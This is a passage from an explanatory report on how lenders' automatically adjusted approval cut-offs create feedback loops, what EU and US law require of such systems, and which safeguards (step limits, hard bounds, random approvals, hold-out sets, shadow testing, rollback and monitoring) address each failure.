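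The instructions reviewers receive may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. None of these studies tested people who approve changes to a threshold, so the error rates they report are only a rough guide to how a lender's reviewers would perform.

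### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and concludes that people can't provide the oversight the policies call for. Green argues that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing it when it does harm. Green would instead make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval before they start.

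Green was writing about governments, but a lender could have the same problem. If it changed each of 200 rules daily, it could show an auditor 73,000 signed approvals a year. Those signatures would make the system look well supervised even if nobody had ever asked whether feature importances should set limits.

Several replies accept that oversight often fails but propose improving it. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine say people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. They want the law to require tests of whether oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight should not be an end in itself. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as one of several layers of protection. It says a company can divide oversight between people at different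 levels and should judge it by how much harm it prevents.

The Allegheny results challenge Green's view more directly, because they show people correcting a faulty system during their normal work. Green accepts that some improvement is possible. But part of the objection would still apply even to excellent reviewers if they could only accept or refuse each change. The lender's reviewer could block a move from 0.80 to 0.75 but could not replace the rule with one based on losses. Somebody needs the power to replace the rule, and needs to use it before the approvals become routine.

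### Four ways to arrange the review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes among people *in the loop*, who approve each decision; people *on the loop*, who monitor the system and step in on exceptions; and people *over the loop*, who set objectives and review overall results. For threshold changes, working over the loop could mean reviewing the cumulative change at intervals or approving a permitted range in advance.

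The table compares the options for 200 rules that change daily. The times per review are assumptions. The last column shows what would happen to a limit that starts at 0.50 and loosens by a total of 1% a week.

| Form of review | Time spent | Hours a year | Effect on the loosening limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adjustment | 10 minutes per change | 12,000 | None, if the reviewer sees only the latest change |
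| Exceptions | 30 minutes on 5% of changes | 1,800 | None, if only changes above 2% count as exceptions |
| Cumulative change each quarter | 1 hour per rule | 800 | The reviewer sees a rise to 0.57 after 13 weeks |
| Range approved in advance | 2 hours per rule once a year | 400 | With a range of 0.45 to 0.55, it stops in the tenth week |

When people review only exceptions, they miss the errors that the selection test fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, checking only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. When the AI flagged all of those errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review therefore helped more than perfecting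 the flags in this simulation. A lender could similarly check a random sample of small adjustments as well as the large ones.

Approving a range in advance lets a reviewer consider its worst value before any harm occurs. In ordinary times, applicants at 0.55 default 18.8% of the time, so every cut-off between 0.45 and 0.55 admits only profitable borrowers. In the recession, the right cut-off falls to 0.375, so the whole range is too loose. The approval therefore needs an expiry date and someone who can withdraw it early. Under these assumptions, combining an approved range with quarterly reviews would take about 1,200 hours a year, a tenth of the time needed to review every change.

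At the money-transfer company Wise, software calculates the thresholds and a person approves each new set. Wise's *Human-in-the-Loop Threshold Management System for Machine Learning Models* describes a program called Threshold UI, which manages these thresholds, the scores above which Wise flags a transfer for investigation. Different customer groups have different thresholds. With 20 groups and 400 possible values for each, there are about 10⁵² combinations, too many for anyone to compare by hand.

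Staff enter their limits, such as a maximum number of suspended transfers a day or a minimum share of fraud to catch in a group, and choose a goal, such as the lowest overall cost. The software then finds cut-offs using a method from *OTLP*, a separate paper by Wise staff (Koseoglu, Traverso and colleagues, 2024). A product manager compares the expected results for each group under the old and new cut-offs, and can put the new ones into service with one click. Wise says this reduced the time for an update from hours or days to minutes, which suggests that human approval need not slow changes down.

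This is a better basis for review than a change in *I*, because the manager can see what the new cut-offs should do to fraud and to legitimate customers. However, Wise publishes no figures on how often managers reject a proposal or how well the approved thresholds perform. A proposal can also sway the person who reviews it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that recommending leniency made bail judges 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Managers could guard against this by writing down an acceptable trade-off before they see the software's choice.

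Comparing each new cut-off only with the previous one can also hide gradual change. Wise already records every run, with its limits, goals and resulting cut-offs. A manager could use those records to compare today's cut-offs with those from a year ago.

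## What do current laws and supervisory rules require?

Legislators and regulators designed most of their rules on automatic approval to govern models and decisions about individual people. An adjustment rule is a separate step that uses a number from the model to change the limit for every later applicant. The hypothetical lender could therefore obey much of the law described here without anyone checking how its limit changed.

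### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this category to ordinary loans, mortgages and credit card limits, but not to premium cards, travel loans or systems that only set prices. The category also excludes loans to companies. The annex lists hiring and public benefits too, but not approving code changes.

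A system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud in credit applications is exempt, but one that flags benefit claims for investigation is high-risk because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments.

Adding a human reviewer would not take the lender's system off the high-risk list, because the Commission's position is that human involvement does not affect classification (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but the exemption does not cover any system that profiles people (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). Predicting a person's chance of default from their finances is profiling.

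The lender's one remaining argument is that its model does not control access to credit, because the lender uses the scores to forecast losses and a plain limit on debt decides who gets a loan. This argument is weak because the model's feature importances shift the limit. But the draft guidelines describe creditworthiness evaluation as assessing one person's ability and willingness to pay, which doesn't obviously fit a model that affects people only through a limit.

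The high-risk duties do not yet apply to the lender. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

The lender might remain outside the Act for longer than that, because the Act will cover a private company's system already in service on that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose the lender starts its loop in November 2027 and the limit falls from 0.80 to 0.50 by 2029. The lender could argue that the design is the formula, which nobody has changed. On that reading, the Act would cover a competitor's system that staff redesign, but not a system that changes its own policy every month. According to the Act's preamble, a significant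 change means much the same as a "substantial modification", but the test for a substantial modification refers back to an initial assessment, which an older system may never have had.

### Must the lender control feedback?

The EU provision closest to the subject is Article 15(4) of the AI Act, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

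This fits the selection problem well, since the lender's own refusals make debt appear less important in the next model. Which systems "continue to learn" is less clear. One that retrains and deploys itself without human help surely does. Hyundai's loan rules look more like a series of new versions, because staff test them every three months and decide whether to adopt them. A lender that had an engineer manually release each monthly model might claim the same, although its feedback loop would work exactly as before.

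Some of the loop's failures also involve no biased output from the model. At a gain of 4, for example, the limit never stops swinging, although the model's estimates stay correct. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness over their lifetime. The lender meets this requirement if "the system" means only the model, but probably not if it includes the limit, because identical applicants get different answers from month to month. The wider reading seems better, because the Act defines AI systems to include software that generates decisions as well as predictions. No court has applied Article 15 to such a loop.

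Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limitations, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It does not require anyone to approve each new limit. The lender could train a loan officer to overturn individual refusals and give a manager a stop button, but still let the limit change without anyone seeing it. Even a duty to review every change would help little if the reviewers missed most of the serious mistakes, as people often did in the experiments described earlier.

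Providers must also monitor their systems after release under a written plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. The template could require a history of thresholds or only of model accuracy, and the difference will matter a lot to a lender like this one.

### Is a new cut-off a substantial modification?

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If every monthly change to the limit counted as a substantial modification, the loop would be unworkable because each change would need its own assessment.

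The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. For systems that keep learning, the European Commission's *Article 43* page adds that changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance" do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The page's text predates the July amendments to that article.

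In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) tests the definition on hypothetical cases. The paper is part of a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or advised. In one case, a company's hiring staff periodically retrain a model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, they use the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr considers both cases ambiguous and says that much depends on what the first assessment anticipated.

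The lender does both of these things every month, and the second follows automatically from the first. Writing its formula into the first assessment may not be enough to make all later changes count as predetermined, because the exemption refers to performance as well as to the system. The formula alone determines very little about performance. It could produce any limit from 0 to 1, so the lender might approve everyone, with 18% of loans defaulting, or approve nobody.

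A range would fit the Act's wording better. If the lender documented that the limit would stay between 0.45 and 0.55, it could also state that it would approve 45% to 55% of applicants and that 13.6% to 14.4% of its loans would default. Those default rates assume that borrowers stay the same, and in the recession described earlier they would rise to between 17.6% and 18.4% even if the limit stayed within its range. The Act does not settle whether performance would still be "predetermined" in that case.

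Another of Schnurr's cases shows why it matters which components are assessed together as one system. A hospital uses one program to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to warn staff when patients deteriorate afterwards. The second program sets its alarm threshold according to the first program's rating. The maker of the first program then releases an update that its change plan covers, so the update probably needs no new assessment. The alarm then behaves differently, although nobody has modified the second program. The lender's model and limit are connected in the same way. If someone assessed them separately, each could pass while the combination went wrong.

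If a lender buys its model and later adds an adjustment rule, the vendor's assessment is unlikely to cover that rule. If the addition counts as a substantial modification, the lender legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The conformity assessment offers limited protection because, for credit scoring, Article 43 of the EU AI Act prescribes internal control, with no outside body involved. The lender would write down the changes it meant to allow, check them against the requirements and approve its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan saves work later, and regulators may not examine it until something has gone wrong.

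### How the US approves medical changes in advance

American medical-device law has a similar arrangement. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on AI devices recommends that the maker describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another. The protocol covers where new data will come from, how retraining will work, what results an update must achieve and what happens if it fails. The guidance allows for updates that software installs automatically, so the regulator can approve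 a range of changes once, without a person having to approve each one.

Suppose a company sells an alarm for falling blood pressure. The plan it submits to the FDA might let the alarm threshold move between two stated values after retraining, provided that each new version caught 95% of the dangerous drops in a fixed set of test records. If a version caught only 93%, the company would keep the old one. The FDA would assess the two values, the test and the 95% standard before they affected any patient.

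The lender's formula would make a poor plan of this kind because the guidance favours a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, while the formula allows any change the feature importances produce. A plan that kept the limit within a stated range and required a test on actual losses before each change would come much closer. But this system covers only medical devices, and an American lender has no equivalent plan to submit to a banking regulator.

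### May software refuse people on its own?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to the lender. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a standard example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a lender relies on a contract or on consent, applicants still have the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

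The EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would not apply to the agency, because it had not refused anyone, and might not apply to the lender, because a person there had formally signed the refusal.

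Moving the limit under the adjustment rule is probably not a decision about a person in the sense of Article 22, although each refusal that follows is. The limit decides the outcome even more directly than SCHUFA's score did, but that score was about one identified woman, and a limit of 0.75 is not about any particular person.

This limits what an appeal can achieve. In the first example, the lender refused an applicant with *x* = 0.78 and a 16.1% chance of default when the limit fell from 0.80 to 0.75. A loan officer reviewing the case would see that the loan was profitable on average and could grant it. But Article 22 does not require the officer to ask why the limit fell, and the next applicant at 0.78 would have to appeal separately.

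In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not make this change because it amended the AI Act and two other laws, not the GDPR. By contrast, the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which set 20 November 2026 as its starting date, adds protections for consumers. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, even for only part of the process, the consumer can request an explanation and a human review of their own case.

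### Who must check a change at an American bank?

The main text for large American banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The three federal banking agencies issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which had guided the industry since 2011. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

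SR 26-2 is guidance and does not oblige anyone to validate a change. The agencies say that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The guidance describes good practice. Validation normally comes before a model's first use and covers the model's design, how its results compare with real outcomes and its performance over time. If performance drifts too far from what the bank expected, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance keeps a central idea of SR 11-7, *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve described in 2011 as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes. They need enough independence and standing to do this.

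The older guidance told banks to review each model at least once a year (ContrarianAI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12* reproduces the passage). SR 26-2 instead lets the frequency depend on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. An annual review would have been too infrequent for the limit that loosened by 1% a week, but it would at least have set a date for checking it. The new guidance also puts less weight on where reviewers sit in the organisation and more on the quality of their work.

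SR 26-2 may not cover the adjustment rule. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. The lender's formula consists of two subtractions and a multiplication, so a bank could list the default model in its inventory and validate it carefully but leave the formula out as simple arithmetic.

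The model could pass validation with the limit at 0.80 by correctly predicting that 16.4% of loans will default. But validators can't judge from that result whether 0.80 is a sensible limit, and at the costs used earlier it is too loose.

Other parts of the guidance support a broader review. It warns that a sound model can still be risky if a bank misuses it, and that extending a model beyond its original purpose calls for further analysis. The lender extended its model in this way when it built the model to estimate defaults and then used the feature importances to move a limit. The guidance also recommends looking at how models interact and at results in light of their business use. Following these passages would mean validating the model and the formula together. A bank could reasonably argue that the narrow definition doesn't require this, and it would face little risk of supervisory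 action unless the loans went bad.

### What must the lender tell a declined applicant?

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the main reasons or explain how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

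Under the simple version of the lender's rule, the reason for a denial is easy to state. The regulation's official commentary requires a lender to disclose any single factor that leads to an automatic denial. The applicant at 0.78 would therefore get a notice citing "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. This reason is true and specific, and it stays the same however often the lender retrains its model. But the lender need not say that the limit was 0.80 a month earlier, because the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

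The leading reason can change if the lender uses the importances as weights in a points score, as in the variant described at the start. That lender computes *I* × *x* + (1 − *I*) × *z* and declines anyone above 0.70. It could choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, one of the methods the commentary accepts. The table shows the result for someone with *x* = 0.80 and *z* = 0.75.

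| *I* | Total score | Debt, points above average | Card use, points above average | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.150 | 0.125 | Debt |
| 0.44 | 0.772 | 0.132 | 0.140 | Card use |

The applicant has the same finances in both rows and is refused both times. If *I* typically varies by 0.04, chance alone would produce a drop of about 0.06 between two monthly models. Someone who applied twice could therefore receive a first notice citing debt and a second citing card use, and each would accurately describe the score in use that day.

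If a model has only two features, the harm is small because the lender can list both. A real model may have dozens, and the commentary to Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A small change in the importances could then remove a reason from the notice. Regulation B requires the reasons to reflect the factors actually scored, so the lender has to keep the model version and weights behind each refusal, but it does not have to ensure that the reasons stay the same across versions.

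EU law can require a fuller explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it would have to give them to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

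The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender could say that the applicant would have got the loan at 0.75 instead of 0.78. That would be correct on the day of the refusal but might be wrong after the next retraining. Because this explanation varies the applicant's data and holds the limit fixed, it would also leave out the reason for the refusal. The applicant's data had not changed, but the limit had, and the same debts would have been acceptable a month earlier.

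## Which safeguards address which failure?

The law lets lenders make most decisions about how the approval cut-off moves, so they have to supply their own safeguards. Some safeguards restrict how the cut-off can move. Others repair the data, test a new cut-off before it affects applicants, or reveal problems afterwards.

### Limits on movement

A *step limit* caps how far the cut-off can move in one adjustment. The lender's worst swing came at a gain of 4, when it alternated between approving everyone and approving a fifth of applicants. If it keeps that gain but limits each move to 0.05, the cut-off falls from 1 to 0.65 in seven rounds. It then oscillates by growing amounts until it alternates between about 0.63 and 0.68. Average profit per applicant rises to $31.14, from $18.40 without the limit.

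The swing is now small, but one applicant in twenty still gets a different answer from one round to the next. A *dead band*, a range of importances that leave the cut-off unchanged, removes the remaining swing. If the lender ignores any *I* between 0.25 and 0.35, the cut-off falls to 0.70 and stops. The band needs the step limit, because at a gain of 4 the cut-off would otherwise jump over it. Those importances correspond to cut-offs from 0.58 to 0.73, a range too wide for a step of 0.05 to cross.

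This is less precise, and stopping at 0.70 instead of 0.655 costs the lender $0.38 per applicant. The band also has to be wider than the noise. If chance variation in *I* has a standard deviation of 0.04, *I* will fall more than 0.05 from the target in about 21% of rounds, even when nothing has changed. Widening the band to 0.08 either side, or averaging the importances over several models, makes this much rarer.

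A step limit does little to protect against late outcomes. When results arrived 12 months late, a gain of 1 took the cut-off from 1 to zero in five months. Limiting each step to 0.05 slowed the fall, but the cut-off still reached 0.07 in the nineteenth month. The lender still has to let loans made under the current cut-off mature before moving it again, which delays its response to real changes.

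Hard bounds protect against more kinds of fault, including a broken data feed, a badly chosen gain and a scheming manager. If the cut-off must stay between 0.50 and 0.75, the lender earns at least $30 per applicant in ordinary times, against a maximum of $31.25. In the recession, it earns between nothing and $10 per applicant within the same range. To choose good bounds, the lender has to calculate its profit at different cut-offs, and that calculation would also give it the best cut-off directly.

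In *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field*, Zhong (2026) suggests that an automated compliance system freeze its threshold when the mix of cases shifts too far from the past, and check a larger sample of the cases it was confident about. This could have stopped the lender's rule from following the faulty feed that recorded a fifth of applicants as having no debts. Like an alarm based on importances, it would miss the recession. Zhong illustrates the idea with account opening at a bank but doesn't compare it with a system that kept adapting.

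### Rules that can only tighten

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), open-source software for controlling AI agents, restricts the direction of a change instead of its size. It gives each agent a risk score based on weighted factors, such as access to personal data, and agents with high scores get more human scrutiny. A company using KYA can set a weight above the software's default but not below it.

Companies can also receive suggested weights from outside, for example after a security incident at another bank. A suggestion has to pass four gates:

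1. **Signature.** The software checks a cryptographic signature to confirm that the suggestion came from a trusted source.
2. **Expiry.** It rejects a suggestion that is out of date by the time it would be saved.
3. **Direction.** It rejects any change that would loosen the company's controls.
4. **Approval.** An operator has to approve the change, unless the company has already listed that weight for automatic updates.

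In Quadri's test, the gates rejected all 1,200 suggestions designed to fail them. This confirms that the checks run, but not that the approved weights are good. Quadri acknowledges that the default weights come largely from expert judgement and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents.

KYA also proposes higher weights after serious incidents inside the company, and an operator decides whether to accept them. A note in the code says "Never auto-tune", warning that automatic changes could create a feedback loop in which one false alarm silently weakens the controls.

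Under the one-way rule, an attacker who steals the key for signing suggestions can make the controls too strict but can't loosen them below the defaults. A similar rule would stop the lender's manager from loosening the debt limit by adding a correlated feature to the model.

False alarms are the main drawback. If each alarm lowers the lender's cut-off by 0.02, nothing can raise it, and six alarms a year are false, then false alarms alone lower the cut-off by 0.12 a year.

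| Year | Cut-off | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.655 | $31.18 |
| 1 | 0.535 | $30.60 |
| 2 | 0.415 | $27.72 |
| 3 | 0.295 | $22.54 |

Because refused applicants produce no outcomes, the tightening continues until someone resets the limit. The lender therefore needs to put a named person in charge of resets and set dates for considering them.

Tightening does less damage in KYA than in lending, because it often means that a person looks at an agent more closely, while for a loan applicant it means a refusal. A rule that allows only tightening also can't stop a loop that keeps tightening. The software company was tightening the whole time its reviews rose from 31% to 70% of code changes.

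### Random approvals

A lender can recover some missing outcomes by approving a few declined applicants at random. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants a month and a cut-off of 0.80, so it declines 2,000. It then lends to a random 100 of those, or 5%. If 25 default, they cost it $20,000, while the 75 who repay earn it $15,000. The net cost is $5,000 a month, or about 1.7% of the $288,000 it earns from its other loans.

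After a year, the lender has made 1,200 of these loans. Once they mature, it knows the default rate above the cut-off to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the cut-off is too strict, the experiment can pay for itself. At a cut-off of 0.50, declined applicants with *x* between 0.50 and 0.625 default 19% of the time, so lending to them earns about $10 per loan.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested random approvals on three real datasets with two machine learning methods. They found that approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was misleading because it was highest when none of these applicants were approved, whereas a measure of how well the model chose whom to reject was highest when some were. Bücker cites another of their findings, that reject inference can raise accuracy over repeated retraining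 while recall, the share of target cases the model identifies, collapses.

The cost of approving a sample of rejected applicants depends on how many applicants a lender rejects. Figures in *Hidden Tails* (2026) show that Lending Club rejected 337,277 of its 390,644 applications in 2012, or 86%. Approving 2% of those rejected would have added about 6,700 loans to the 53,367 it made, an increase of 13%. Approving 5% would have increased the number of loans by 32%. A lender that rejects this many applicants could sample a smaller share and still get plenty of loans to learn from.

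The random approvals also have to continue, because applicants change their behaviour when the policy changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a setting where people respond to the published rule before they apply, and the lender sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Outcomes collected under last year's limit may not describe the people declined under this year's.

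To use the random approvals in training, the lender has to count each one 20 times, since it represents 20 declined applicants. This gives the model the full range of debts, but the adjustment rule no longer works. The rule with a target of 0.30 settled only because refusing indebted applicants lowered *I*. With the weighted random approvals included, *I* is 0.50 at every cut-off. At a gain of 1, the rule would lower the cut-off by 0.20 each round until it reached zero. A target of 0.50 would leave the cut-off wherever it started.

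### Who bears the cost of random approvals

The $5,000 leaves out the harm to borrowers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination in AI-assisted decisions, notes that a wrongly approved applicant who later defaults suffers a delayed harm. Before making the loans, the lender expects about 25 such defaults a month. It can reduce the harm by offering smaller loans or choosing applicants close to the cut-off, but both make the results less informative. People may repay a small loan more easily than a large one, and the lender learns little about applicants near 1 from those just above 0.80.

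The other 1,900 declined applicants may also object, since some have the same finances as people who got loans. A lottery is easier to defend than a manager's choice because everyone in it has the same chance. If the lender quietly left out a neighbourhood or age group, that defence would be weaker, and the lender would still have no outcome data for that group.

Random approval is unacceptable when a mistake could seriously harm someone else or can't be undone. A software company shouldn't release a random sample of code changes that it suspects would expose customers' data. It can instead send reviewers a random sample of the changes it would have approved automatically, which takes only their time. A lender should likewise exclude from random approval anyone it has good reason to think a loan would push into hardship, even though it then won't learn how those people would have repaid.

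### A comparison group outside the loop

A *hold-out set* shows what happens to people the policy doesn't affect at all, whereas random approvals cover people it would have refused. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, where a risk score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. When treatment succeeds, high-risk patients stay healthy, so a new model trained on their outcomes would underestimate the risk. The researchers propose leaving a random group of patients unscored, having doctors treat them according to the best practice without a score, and training the next model on that group alone.

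Patients in the hold-out group get less accurate decisions, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have such a group, because everyone else would then get a worse score. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm can be limited so that it grows with the population to the power 2/3. A population a thousand times larger would then have a hundred times the harm, so the harm per person would fall by nine tenths. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) adds that the hold-out group also serves as the control group of a trial. Since the two groups differ only in whether doctors see a score, comparing them shows whether the score helps.

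The lender could do the same with its payment plan by leaving a random group of indebted borrowers without the offer. It could also keep a random group of applicants on an old cut-off of 0.80 and apply the new cut-off of 0.655 to the rest. The new cut-off earns $2.38 more per applicant, but profits vary so much between loans that the lender would need about 270,000 applicants under each cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

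Comparing the two policies takes far less data if we look only at the applicants they treat differently. Applicants who score between 0.655 and 0.80 default 21.6% of the time, and distinguishing that from the break-even rate of 20% takes about 5,000 loans. The old policy would produce that many loans in this range from about 34,000 applicants.

### Trying a cut-off before using it

PayPal controls its staff's use of AI models through a central gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company introduces new spending limits. A limit can first run in *shadow mode*, in which the software records whom it would have blocked but blocks nobody. A small group can then try it for a fixed period. Business units can propose changes, but nobody can approve their own request, and the system can detect edits made after the approver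 read it. If an update fails to load, the last working version stays in force.

Shadow mode suits spending limits because PayPal can see the effects immediately. A lender has to wait a year or more for outcomes, and it can judge only cut-offs stricter than the live one because it doesn't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

A silent trial also fails to show the feedback. Suppose the lender approves everyone and silently runs the rule with a gain of 4. The rule recommends a cut-off of 0.20 every month and looks stable. The large swings start only when the lender follows the recommendation. Releasing the rule to 5% of applicants has a similar problem if the model still trains mostly on loans to the other 95%. To test the loop, the lender would have to train a separate model on the test group's loans and wait for them to mature.

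Replaying past cases is faster, but some outcomes are still missing. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests new payment-fraud rules by replay and estimates the outcomes of blocked payments when deciding which to let through. In a check against the true outcomes, the system selected the same type of payment when it used the estimates, but a slightly wider range. Compared with a fixed model, it caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud using the estimates and 15.0 more using the true outcomes. The system loosened its rules only within one risk group, which limited the damage a bad estimate could do.

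A lender should also test its approval threshold on cases that the model didn't train on. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared ways of keeping a decision model reliable as data changed. When the change harmed the model, retesting the threshold in every period kept the promised reliability more often than any method that retrained the model. Retesting also needed more checked cases. In one data stream, it needed 190 more per 1,000 than the paper's own retraining loop, which recovered in that stream when its threshold was tested on cases kept out of retraining.

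### Which earlier version to compare with

Each new cut-off can pass every test while performance slowly declines. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug testing. They simulated a company that kept updating a diagnostic model. Each update made one of two accuracy measures 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. These updates kept passing a test that allowed a drop of up to 5 points from the previous version, although ten of them would leave both measures 6.25 points lower.

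The researchers prevented this by comparing each update with every previously approved version and limiting the expected number of bad approvals over time. However, in a simulation where the updates alternated between good and bad spells, a simpler test gave better average performance than this stricter one. Their guarantees also assume that the versions' relative performance stays fairly constant, and a recession could change it.

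The lender can also benefit from the same idea. Suppose the cut-off starts at 0.625 and rises in steps of 0.02, and the lender accepts each step unless it lowers earnings by more than $0.50 per applicant compared with the previous cut-off. The cut-off can reach 0.785, where the lender earns $2.05 less per applicant than at the start. If the lender instead compares each new cut-off with all the earlier ones, it stops at 0.685, having lost $0.29 per applicant.

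### Records and rollback

These comparisons require good records. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends keeping thresholds outside the model and recording the model version, policy version, probabilities and final result for each decision. The company can then replay old decisions under a different policy without retraining. The lender should also record *I*, the target and the gain, since a reviewer can't tell from a cut-off of 0.75 alone how it was calculated.

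*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports two mistakes that show the value of such records. The researchers couldn't reproduce one of their published results, partly because they hadn't kept the individual outputs. In another test, the program running their models replaced some model files partway through without being instructed to. They had recorded the versions only at the start, so their report listed the wrong ones.

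Rollback restores an earlier cut-off but doesn't correct the data. After the faulty feed raised the lender's cut-off from 0.655 to 0.90, returning it to 0.655 would stop the extra loans that the looser limit allowed, but it wouldn't undo the loans already made. The false zeros would still be in the training data, so the next model would again give an *I* of about 0.05, and the rule would raise the cut-off back to 0.90. To prevent this, the lender also has to stop the rule and remove or correct the bad records.

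### What to monitor

The lender should compare the current cut-off with last year's as well as last month's, and track approval rates by group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a company can calculate approval rates without knowing outcomes, but that comparing outcomes only among accepted people misses unfairness among those rejected. Random approvals help fill this gap, but slowly for small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the 1,200 random loans, the lender knows the group's default rate only to within about eight percentage points.

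Default rates near the cut-off show whether it is too loose. About 500 applicants a month fall between 0.75 and 0.80, so the lender can collect the 1,200 loans it needs in under three months, but it must then wait for them to mature. In the recession, loans just below a cut-off of 0.655 would default about 24% of the time.

A *reference model* helps explain why the importances change. The lender trains it on a random sample of all applicants, approved regardless of their debts, and never uses it to set the cut-off. If *I* falls from 0.50 to 0.39 in the live model but stays at 0.50 in the reference model, the lender's refusals caused the fall. If it falls to 0.39 in both, either the borrowers or the mix of applicants has changed.

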